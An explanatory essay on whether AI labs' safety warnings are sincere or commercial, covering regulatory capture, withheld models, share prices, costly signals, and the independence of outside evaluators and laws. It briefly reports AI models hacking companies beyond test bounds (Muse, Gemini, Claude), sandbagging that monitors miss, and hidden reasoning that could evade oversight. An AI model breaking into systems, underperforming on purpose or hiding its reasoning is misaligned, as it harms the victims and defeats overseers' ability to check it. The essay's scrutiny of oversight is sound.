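The second accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. Aidan Gomez, founder of a smaller lab called Cohere, asks whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should define safety standards for the whole world. David Sacks argues that labs can slow down without anyone's approval, so when they ask for government intervention they are really asking for protection from competition. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's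 *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the labs' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that governments should not let the labs form a "safety cartel". Some of these critics may have interests of their own, since Gomez competes with the larger labs and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

The rules that companies ask for are the best evidence on regulatory capture. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on safety tests, Anthropic would spend about 0.025% of its $81 billion in annual sales, while a company with sales of $200 million would spend 10%. Amodei's proposed law would avoid this problem. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would apply only to frontier companies, let US states set stricter rules and leave companies liable for damage. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing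 smaller companies. He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor, which would most restrict whichever lab had the best model, often Anthropic.

This is good evidence against the charge that Amodei wants to crush companies like Cohere, at least while they stay behind the frontier. The evidence is weaker for developers of open models. A company can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so a law requiring it to do so could keep open models away from the frontier altogether. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, calls the timing of the labs' appeals "very suspicious" because Chinese open models are undercutting the labs on price. She thinks the labs have both safety and commercial concerns.

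Slowing down together could also benefit the labs commercially. If they all delayed training their next models by six months, each would save a great deal on computing power and lose few customers to the others. In other industries, executives can go to prison for agreements that have this effect, which is why Amodei wants an exemption from competition law and why von Thun talks about a cartel. An agreement to slow down might still make people safer, but officials should not assume that the labs would be making a sacrifice.

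Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes the third accusation. She told the Associated Press that people are "once again" talking about existential risk while neglecting present dangers, such as military systems that already help to kill people. She has a point about public debate, where extinction easily crowds out other topics. But to show that the warnings cause this neglect, she would need evidence that people care less about present harms after hearing them. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported survey experiments that tested this with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

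Legislators have limited time, so experiments on survey participants' worries don't settle whether talk of extinction delays laws on surveillance or weapons. But the labs have recently warned about nearer dangers too. Amodei's September essay also covers cyberattacks and economic disruption, and one of his two reasons for slowing down was an attack that had already happened.

### GPT-2 and Mythos

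In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. News reports described an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype. That August, two recent computer science graduates released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

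OpenAI was wrong about how much harm GPT-2 would do, though machine-written spam did become common once models improved. The company had no product to sell at the time, so its warning is harder to explain as advertising, but it did need money. It set up a profit-making arm the month after the announcement, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The publicity may well have helped OpenAI raise money, but that doesn't show that it withheld the model to get publicity.

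Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* claims that AI companies' warnings have been the same "song" since 2019. One false alarm is a reason to check the next warning more carefully. But the evidence had changed by April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic had already seen Mythos find flaws in important software and write attacks that exploited them.

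The day after Anthropic's announcement, researchers at the security company AISLE found that widely available models could already find some of the same flaws, Axios reported. They isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small, cheap models, sometimes with hints. All eight models they tried spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos's main achievements.

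This usefully corrects the idea that only Mythos could recognise such flaws. But the small models had a much easier job, because AISLE had already found the right piece of code for them, while Mythos had to search whole programs. A model that called all code faulty would pass a test containing only faulty code, so a buyer would want to know how often each model raised false alarms on sound code. AISLE's chief executive, Stanislav Fort, told Axios that limiting the release made "more sense" if Anthropic was worried about Mythos writing attacks, rather than just finding bugs. AISLE sells AI security tools, so it also had a commercial reason to play down how much having the best model matters.

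Anthropic seems to have been right that Mythos was dangerous, but its advantage was narrower than the publicity suggested. Amodei later used the model to argue for stronger laws, writing in his June essay that it proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of strategic importance. Sincere and cynical advocates would both use their best example, so we can infer little about his motives from this.

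### The day Anthropic's shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei announced the training delay, and closed at $106.45, according to ABC News. Many other technology shares also rose that day, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) shows, so the rise in Anthropic's shares is not enough to conclude that investors reward talk of danger or that Amodei knew they would.

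| Shares | Rise on November 30 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15.9% |
| Seagate and Western Digital (data storage) | More than 10% each |
| Palo Alto Networks (cybersecurity) | 10.1% |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | 8.3% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | 7.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite index | 1.45% |

AI shares were recovering from a selloff in which Anthropic had fallen below its $83 offer price, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. Index funds also had to buy Anthropic that day because the index compiler MSCI was about to add the company to its indexes. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated news summary, lists the MSCI change and a favourable revenue estimate as good for the shares and the delay as bad.

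Economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement by subtracting the change they would have expected without it. Even if Anthropic's shares normally moved three times as much as the Nasdaq index, the market would explain only about 4.4 percentage points of the rise, leaving 11.5. But the shares had also risen by roughly 11% on the previous trading day, without an essay from Amodei, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). They had traded for only six days before the announcement, too few to give a good idea of how much they moved on a normal day. They kept rising afterwards, reaching $123.20 on December 3, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*.

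Investors may already have known about the delay. Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it was delaying pre-training of a new model by more than a month to protect the model from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned such pauses could cost it revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay that Amodei announced in November, and complains that Anthropic presented it as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards. The two descriptions probably refer to the same delay, although Amodei also gave improving alignment as a reason.

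According to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), the investment site Motley Fool concluded that the essay was not driving the price, but suggested that investors might see the delay as a relief because it eased their fears of regulation. If so, caution can raise the share price, which gives Anthropic a substantial commercial reason to look careful. As many as 303 million shares were due to become available for sale on December 15, and the day's rise of $14.57 a share added about $4.4 billion to their value.

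But people often profit from things they would have done anyway. Even if the essay had caused the whole rise, we still wouldn't know why Amodei wrote it. Internal messages about the timing would be much better evidence of his motive, and so would Anthropic's behaviour the next time a delay seemed likely to push its shares down.

### What a warning costs

A warning is more credible if giving it hurts the company and would not have been worthwhile if the warning were false. Economists call this a costly signal. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. If a degree is much harder work for less able people, fewer of them will find it worth getting, so an employer can infer something about ability from a degree even if the student learned nothing useful.

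Suppose a lab withholds a model that it says is dangerous. Let C be the sales it loses, B the value of the publicity, and H the damage it would have had to pay for if it had released a dangerous model. An honest lab gains from withholding the model if B + H is greater than C. A lab that is bluffing avoids no damage, so it gains only if B is greater than C. Withholding the model is therefore a credible warning when

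B < C < B + H

If a lab withholds a model it says is dangerous, it might gain publicity worth $50 million and lose $200 million in sales. If the warning is honest and withholding the model also avoids $500 million in damage, the lab comes out $350 million ahead. A bluffing lab avoids no damage, so it loses $150 million. But a lab without enough computers to serve the model to many customers might lose only $20 million in sales, and bluffing would then make it $30 million. Outsiders deciding how seriously to take the warning therefore need to know whether the lab could have sold the model.

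Companies risk much less by publishing essays. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* contrasts the labs' June warnings with their new models, free offers to developers and filings to go public, and suggests that calling for international coordination "costs nothing". That is slightly unfair, because Trump publicly accused Amodei of masquerading as a "perfect little angel", and a company that depends on the government's goodwill could be hurt by a quarrel with the president. Still, an essay calling for caution is weak evidence of sincerity when the company is launching products at its usual pace.

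Shelving the nearly finished GPT-6.1 Astra was a signal that required a larger sacrifice from OpenAI. Anthropic's record is harder to judge. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. That would be a serious sacrifice, but the estimate is his own, and Anthropic had said it never formally planned to release that version generally. Outsiders also never saw the original date for the training run it later delayed. Tech Trenches accepts that the date moved, since lying in a prospectus is legally risky, but points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its listing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

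Supporting binding rules costs a company little if the rules are unlikely to pass. Suppose a compulsory 90-day wait would cost a lab $2 billion. If the lab's endorsement raises the chance of such a law from 5% to 6%, the endorsement costs it $20 million on average, which may be less than the goodwill is worth. Because Trump opposed new regulation, endorsing a federal law in 2026 had a fairly low expected cost. A company gives better evidence of its sincerity when it backs a bill that is close to passing and would hurt it more than its rivals.

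Coxon resigned before any of his shares had vested. Few employees can afford to give up shares for publicity, so his decision is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. It also isn't evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere, since he was criticising the company. Kokotajlo, who had put his own OpenAI shares at risk, told Associated Press that he advised Coxon before the resignation. Both seem sincere, but their views can't be counted as independent.

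### Warnings from people with less to gain

The labs' defenders reply that the warnings became louder because events became more alarming, a view Hindustan Times shares. KTVU's list of incidents supports this view, because it includes failures at companies other than the two that warn most. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test left it connected to the internet. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two.

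Google disclosed those attacks only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. A company that considered break-ins good advertising would probably not keep them secret for months. The advertising theory better explains claims that a model is too powerful to release than admissions that someone left a connection open.

Marketing also doesn't easily explain why some of the warnings came so early, or why some come from people outside the companies. Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, years before Anthropic had anything to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gives similar warnings from a university. Scientists can enjoy attention and be wrong, but Hinton and Bengio don't need customers to believe that Claude or ChatGPT is powerful.

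If the labs were exaggerating for profit, one would expect informed people with no product to sell to be calmer. Some are, including Narayanan and Kapoor, but others think the labs understate the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei's view that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and argues that making them that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Kokotajlo, who founded the group, suspects that the labs' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act, and so avoid stricter measures. Sacks also distrusts the labs' motives, but he thinks they are inventing a reason for regulation.

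A warning can be true even if the motive for giving it is purely profit. A roofer who says your roof is about to leak wants the work, but it is still sensible to go up and look. Similarly, when a lab warns that its model can break into hospital computer systems, officials can have someone outside the lab test the model on a copy of those systems.

### Discounting reassurance and alarm

Readers can judge what a company says about its model separately from what the company wants people to do in response. An official could accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still refuse to exempt the labs from competition law. The evidence for the danger comes mostly from tests and incidents, while the case for an exemption depends on what companies would do with it. Someone could also agree with Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules and still believe the danger is real.

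A company's statement is also weaker evidence if the company would have said the same thing had the opposite been true. A lab would probably call its model well aligned in either case, so that claim should carry little weight. The same goes for a vague warning that its next model will be astonishingly powerful. A lab has much less reason to invent the finding that its monitors miss most of a model's deliberate underperformance, because customers might worry about it and rivals could use it. Specific claims also deserve more trust than expressions of dread because other people can check them, as AISLE did with a named flaw in FreeBSD.

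A claim deserves the least skepticism when people with opposing interests agree on it. Hugging Face and OpenAI had strong reasons to describe the July attack differently, and METR had its own access to the evidence, yet all three agree on the main facts. They disagree more about why the attack happened, so readers should be less sure of the cause.

An AI company usually has more to gain from saying its current model is safe than from warning of danger. Yet some people dismiss every warning from a company as marketing while accepting its assurances of safety.

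## Outside checks and how independent they are

An outsider who can see a lab's records can test its reassurances and its warnings alike. People usually call such outsiders independent, but the word covers several things that a reader can check separately:

- who chooses the assessor
- who pays
- what the assessor can see
- who controls what it publishes
- where its staff come from and go to
- whether a bad finding can stop anything

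An assessor can be independent of a lab in one way but not in another. For instance, a charity that takes no money from a lab may still need the lab's permission to look at anything.

### Four evaluators compared

In this table, "strong" means that the evaluator depends little on the lab it is assessing.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Weak: usually the lab | Weak: usually the lab | Weak: the lab | Partial: the government sets its work, but labs grant early access |
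| Who pays | Strong: donors and public bodies, though labs give free use of models | Unclear: began on charitable grants | Weak: investors, and labs as customers | Strong: British taxpayers |
| Access | Strong at Anthropic, mixed elsewhere | Weak for Astra: three days | Partial: models before release | Partial: models before release, some with safeguards off |
| Publication | Partial: labs can redact | Partial: OpenAI printed its findings and caveats | Weak: mostly in the labs' own documents | Partial: publishes its own reports, but respects labs' secrets |
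| Staff | Partial: hires from the same pool as the labs | Unclear | Unclear | Partial: has hired senior people from labs |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None | None |

METR gets most of its funding from donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*, so it doesn't need a lab's money to keep operating.

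Some of METR's donors have ties to Anthropic. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. It also thanks Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in the same round. There is no sign that either man has influenced METR's findings, some of which have been awkward for Anthropic.

METR's weakness as an outside check is that it usually needs a company's invitation. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and marks 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. A lab that expected a bad result could choose not to invite METR, and outsiders might never learn that it had considered an assessment.

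Evaluators and labs also recruit the same people. Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing these tests. Barnes has written that METR competes with the labs for talent. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic later has a reason to soften criticism of the company.

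Irregular probably has the most to lose from annoying a lab, because it sells its services to the companies whose models it tests. It also supplied the test environment from which Claude broke into real organisations, which gave it an interest in how Anthropic explained the failure. AISI has no such commercial tie, but no British law requires labs to give it models before release. AISI also helps fund METR, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they had no connection.

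### How Gujarat changed its pollution audits

Studies of drug trials and credit ratings suggest that paying for an assessment can affect the result. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. The state already required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor from those the regulator had approved.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year trial with 473 factories. They left about half of them under the old system. For the rest, they made three changes at the start:

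- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.

In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from having more honest auditors.

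The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The regulator could also punish or close factories, which gave them a reason to care about honest reports.

Current AI schemes copy only parts of this. Donors fund METR, which separates it from the labs' money roughly as the central fund did for auditors. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and nobody routinely repeats a sample of an evaluator's tests. Such re-checks can strongly deter falsification. If each measurement has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten has about an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

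A public body could collect a fee from every frontier lab, choose an evaluator at random from a qualified pool, and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. This would be harder than in Gujarat because an engineer can measure soot again and get the right answer, but no instrument measures a model's willingness to deceive. Still, a second team could find out whether the first had tested as thoroughly as it said.

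### Testing Anthropic's claim about its own speed

In autumn 2026, outsiders had an unusually good chance to check Anthropic's claim about how much AI was speeding up its work on new models. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to make each model safe.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, and put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

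METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

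Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic and METR were measuring different things. METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's progress now with its progress in an earlier period, whatever caused the change. Anthropic's card asks how much of a speed-up AI caused. Suppose progress used to run at a rate of 1 and now runs at 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase, other causes added 0.18, and without the extra help from AI the rate would be 1.18. The speed-up from that extra help is then

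1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

This is less than a doubling and close to what the September card reported. But Anthropic's staff were already using AI in the earlier period. If it made them 25% faster then, the speed-up compared with having no AI is about 1.6 × 1.25, or 2. Both documents could therefore be right, because the speed-up depends on whether the comparison is with last year's AI or with none.

They also used different evidence. METR included unreleased models that finished training as late as October, which is why its figure is higher than the 1.7 in another Anthropic system card, for Haiku 5.5. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. One year may also be too short for faster progress to count as "sustained". The index measures tasks that are easy to score, so it may exaggerate the models' improvement at ordinary work.

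The August wording compares poorly with the September card. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had chosen the more reassuring description of a very close result, though that doesn't make its public statement false.

The choice mattered for Anthropic's policy, which has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed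 the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already disputed Anthropic's estimate that progress would not double until AI helped its staff about ten times as much as it did then. By October, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers such self-reports very weak evidence. But if they are even roughly consistent over time, progress had about doubled long before staff reported a tenfold increase in AI's help.

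Access made these findings possible, but outsiders can't check most of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest.

### Evaluators inside the lab

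In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access), and OpenAI promised to do the same. Conrad Stosz used to lead CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and now works for Transluce, which also tests models. He told the Associated Press that it was "a little ambiguous" what embedding meant. He also pointed out that the companies were setting the terms of their own audits and picking the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight by CAISI.

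Anthropic has since given six METR employees company laptops, office space and much the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access the company is developing.

| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Material for one narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
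| Middle | More internal information | Their findings, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly |
| Highest | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the middle level |

Only METR has reached the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity charity, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. An evaluator at that level is closer to a consultant than an auditor, because Anthropic can keep the evaluator's findings private.

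Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or practices, and it can demand redactions only in defined categories. This is an improvement on what Anthropic first wanted, since Reuters had reported days earlier that it and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. But METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. The lack of access to the architecture could matter a great deal, because an architectural change might let a model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

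OpenAI took a first step with its November agreements, under which Apollo is to assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models might subvert the company. Whether those assessors become embedded the way METR is at Anthropic will depend on what they can see without asking first.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Bank inspectors, however, work for an authority that can give the bank orders, and the bank can't choose or remove them. METR's staff have no such authority behind them and work at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

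Bank inspectors can become too close to the banks they supervise. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it supervised banks. In 2009 he reported a culture of deference to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen inspectors begin to adopt the banks' point of view within three weeks. Evaluators who eat lunch with an AI lab's safety team will probably come to like its members. They may then find it hard to write that the team's work is inadequate, particularly if the lab can end the arrangement.

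METR's record is encouraging here. In May it published its finding that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey behind it. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. This shows one company tolerating criticism from one evaluator, at a time when the company wanted to be known for openness. Fixed contracts, rotating the staff, and having someone other than the lab decide whether to renew their access would each offer better protection than the company's goodwill.

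### What the law checks

The rules differ most in whether anyone has to verify what a company says.

| Rule | What it covers | Who checks | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, serious incidents and false statements about catastrophic risk | State officials, mostly from companies' own reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | A new state office | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
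| EU AI Act | Testing and risk management for the most capable models | The EU AI Office, which can run its own evaluations | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales, or an order to restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House Accord | Internal controls | An outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing a court can enforce |
| US securities law | Misleading statements to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission and the courts | Damages and penalties |
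| US consumer law | Deceptive claims to customers | The Federal Trade Commission | Orders, and sometimes penalties |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum fine equals about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's sales at the October rate, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. Illinois has its own transparency law, SB 315.

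Two other California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. If developers could choose among those bodies, the most lenient might win the most business, and the legal defence would make its certificate more attractive. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register helps people identify a bad auditor afterwards, but it may not prevent bad audits, since Gujarat's auditors needed official approval too.

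The EU has the strongest outside powers over AI companies. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, described the EU AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, effective August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and fine a company for giving it misleading information. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's annual sales, at its October rate, would be about $2.4 billion. The office still needs people who understand frontier models, which is one reason it pays METR for technical help.

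Six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord in September. An outside auditor could tell a company's board about problems it would otherwise not hear about. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure, not a legal penalty.

Laws against false claims can be enforced without anyone inspecting the model in advance. In September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into the labs. Under US law, advertisers need a reasonable basis for factual claims. OpenAI's statement that Astra is the best aligned model in the world could be hard to support with tests of OpenAI's models alone, though the company might defend it as ordinary boasting.

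Investors who sue over false statements in a prospectus don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to show intent or recklessness. In 2024 two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 over false claims that exaggerated their use of AI. These laws protect people who lost money on the shares, so someone whose hospital shut down because of a rogue agent would need a different kind of lawsuit.

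None of this would have helped much with Anthropic's August report. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible interpretation of an estimate just below two, but only someone with the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

Employees can see such documents too. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. For an employee who knows that a listed lab has misled investors, that award could make up for the pay she would lose if she lost her job. A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would cover reports of AI dangers more directly.

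The law Amodei proposed in November could block training or deployment, and would go much further than the American rules. The Associated Press reports that he wants "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, as well as evaluators with employee-like access. Lotz adds that Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

This is the only proposal from a lab that would let an outsider's finding stop a training run in the United States, and it would apply to a model before the company began using it. Its value would depend on details the licence doesn't specify. If labs could choose and pay their licensed testers, the law would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, with far more money at stake. A tester that could stop a model worth billions of dollars would also come under far more pressure than one that can only write a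 report.

### Cost, secrecy, competence and capture

The direct cost of outside checks is small for the largest labs. METR's review of Anthropic took about half a person-year. If each person-year cost $1 million, the review would have cost about $500,000, less than 0.001% of Anthropic's annual sales. Waiting for results would cost much more. A small company would find both the review and the wait harder to afford, so it makes sense to require such checks only at the frontier.

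Qualified evaluators are scarcer than money. If METR put six staff into each of the five main labs, it would need 30. Its website lists 25 technical staff outside its leadership, and they have other work to do. If a law required embedded evaluators at every lab next month, many of the posts would go to people who don't know what to look for.

Labs have better grounds for worrying about secrecy. METR explains in its account of how it protects information that it sorts confidential material into six levels and restricts who can see the most sensitive. Even so, it had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but each organisation that holds a lab's secrets is another possible target for thieves.

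Anthropic also has a safety argument for its redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that they make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may well be right, but the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic decides what to remove.

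Companies don't always need to withhold so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the four participating labs withheld nothing important to its conclusions. For more sensitive reviews, a government body with suitable security could read the full version and rule on disputed redactions. The public would still not see the evidence, but it would no longer have to take the word of an evaluator whose report the company could redact.

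Developers also know their models best. Ashootosh Chand of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat told Business Standard that this makes it reasonable for them to run their own safety evaluations, although he sees an "inherent tension" when they also certify the results. Outsiders do make mistakes. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, now at METR, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR says its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during the review. But METR's team came to a very different view after seeing the internal data, which suggests it had lacked information more than skill.

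Evaluators can also be biased towards alarm. METR's stated mission assumes that people could lose control of advanced AI, and several of its donors give money because they fear that. A finding that progress has doubled makes METR's work seem more urgent and could help it raise money. David Sacks, who thinks the fears are invented, would have reason to distrust such an evaluator even if no lab had ever given it anything. Assigning evaluators by lottery from a pool that included sceptics, and having a second team repeat their tests, would guard against both this bias and the labs' influence.
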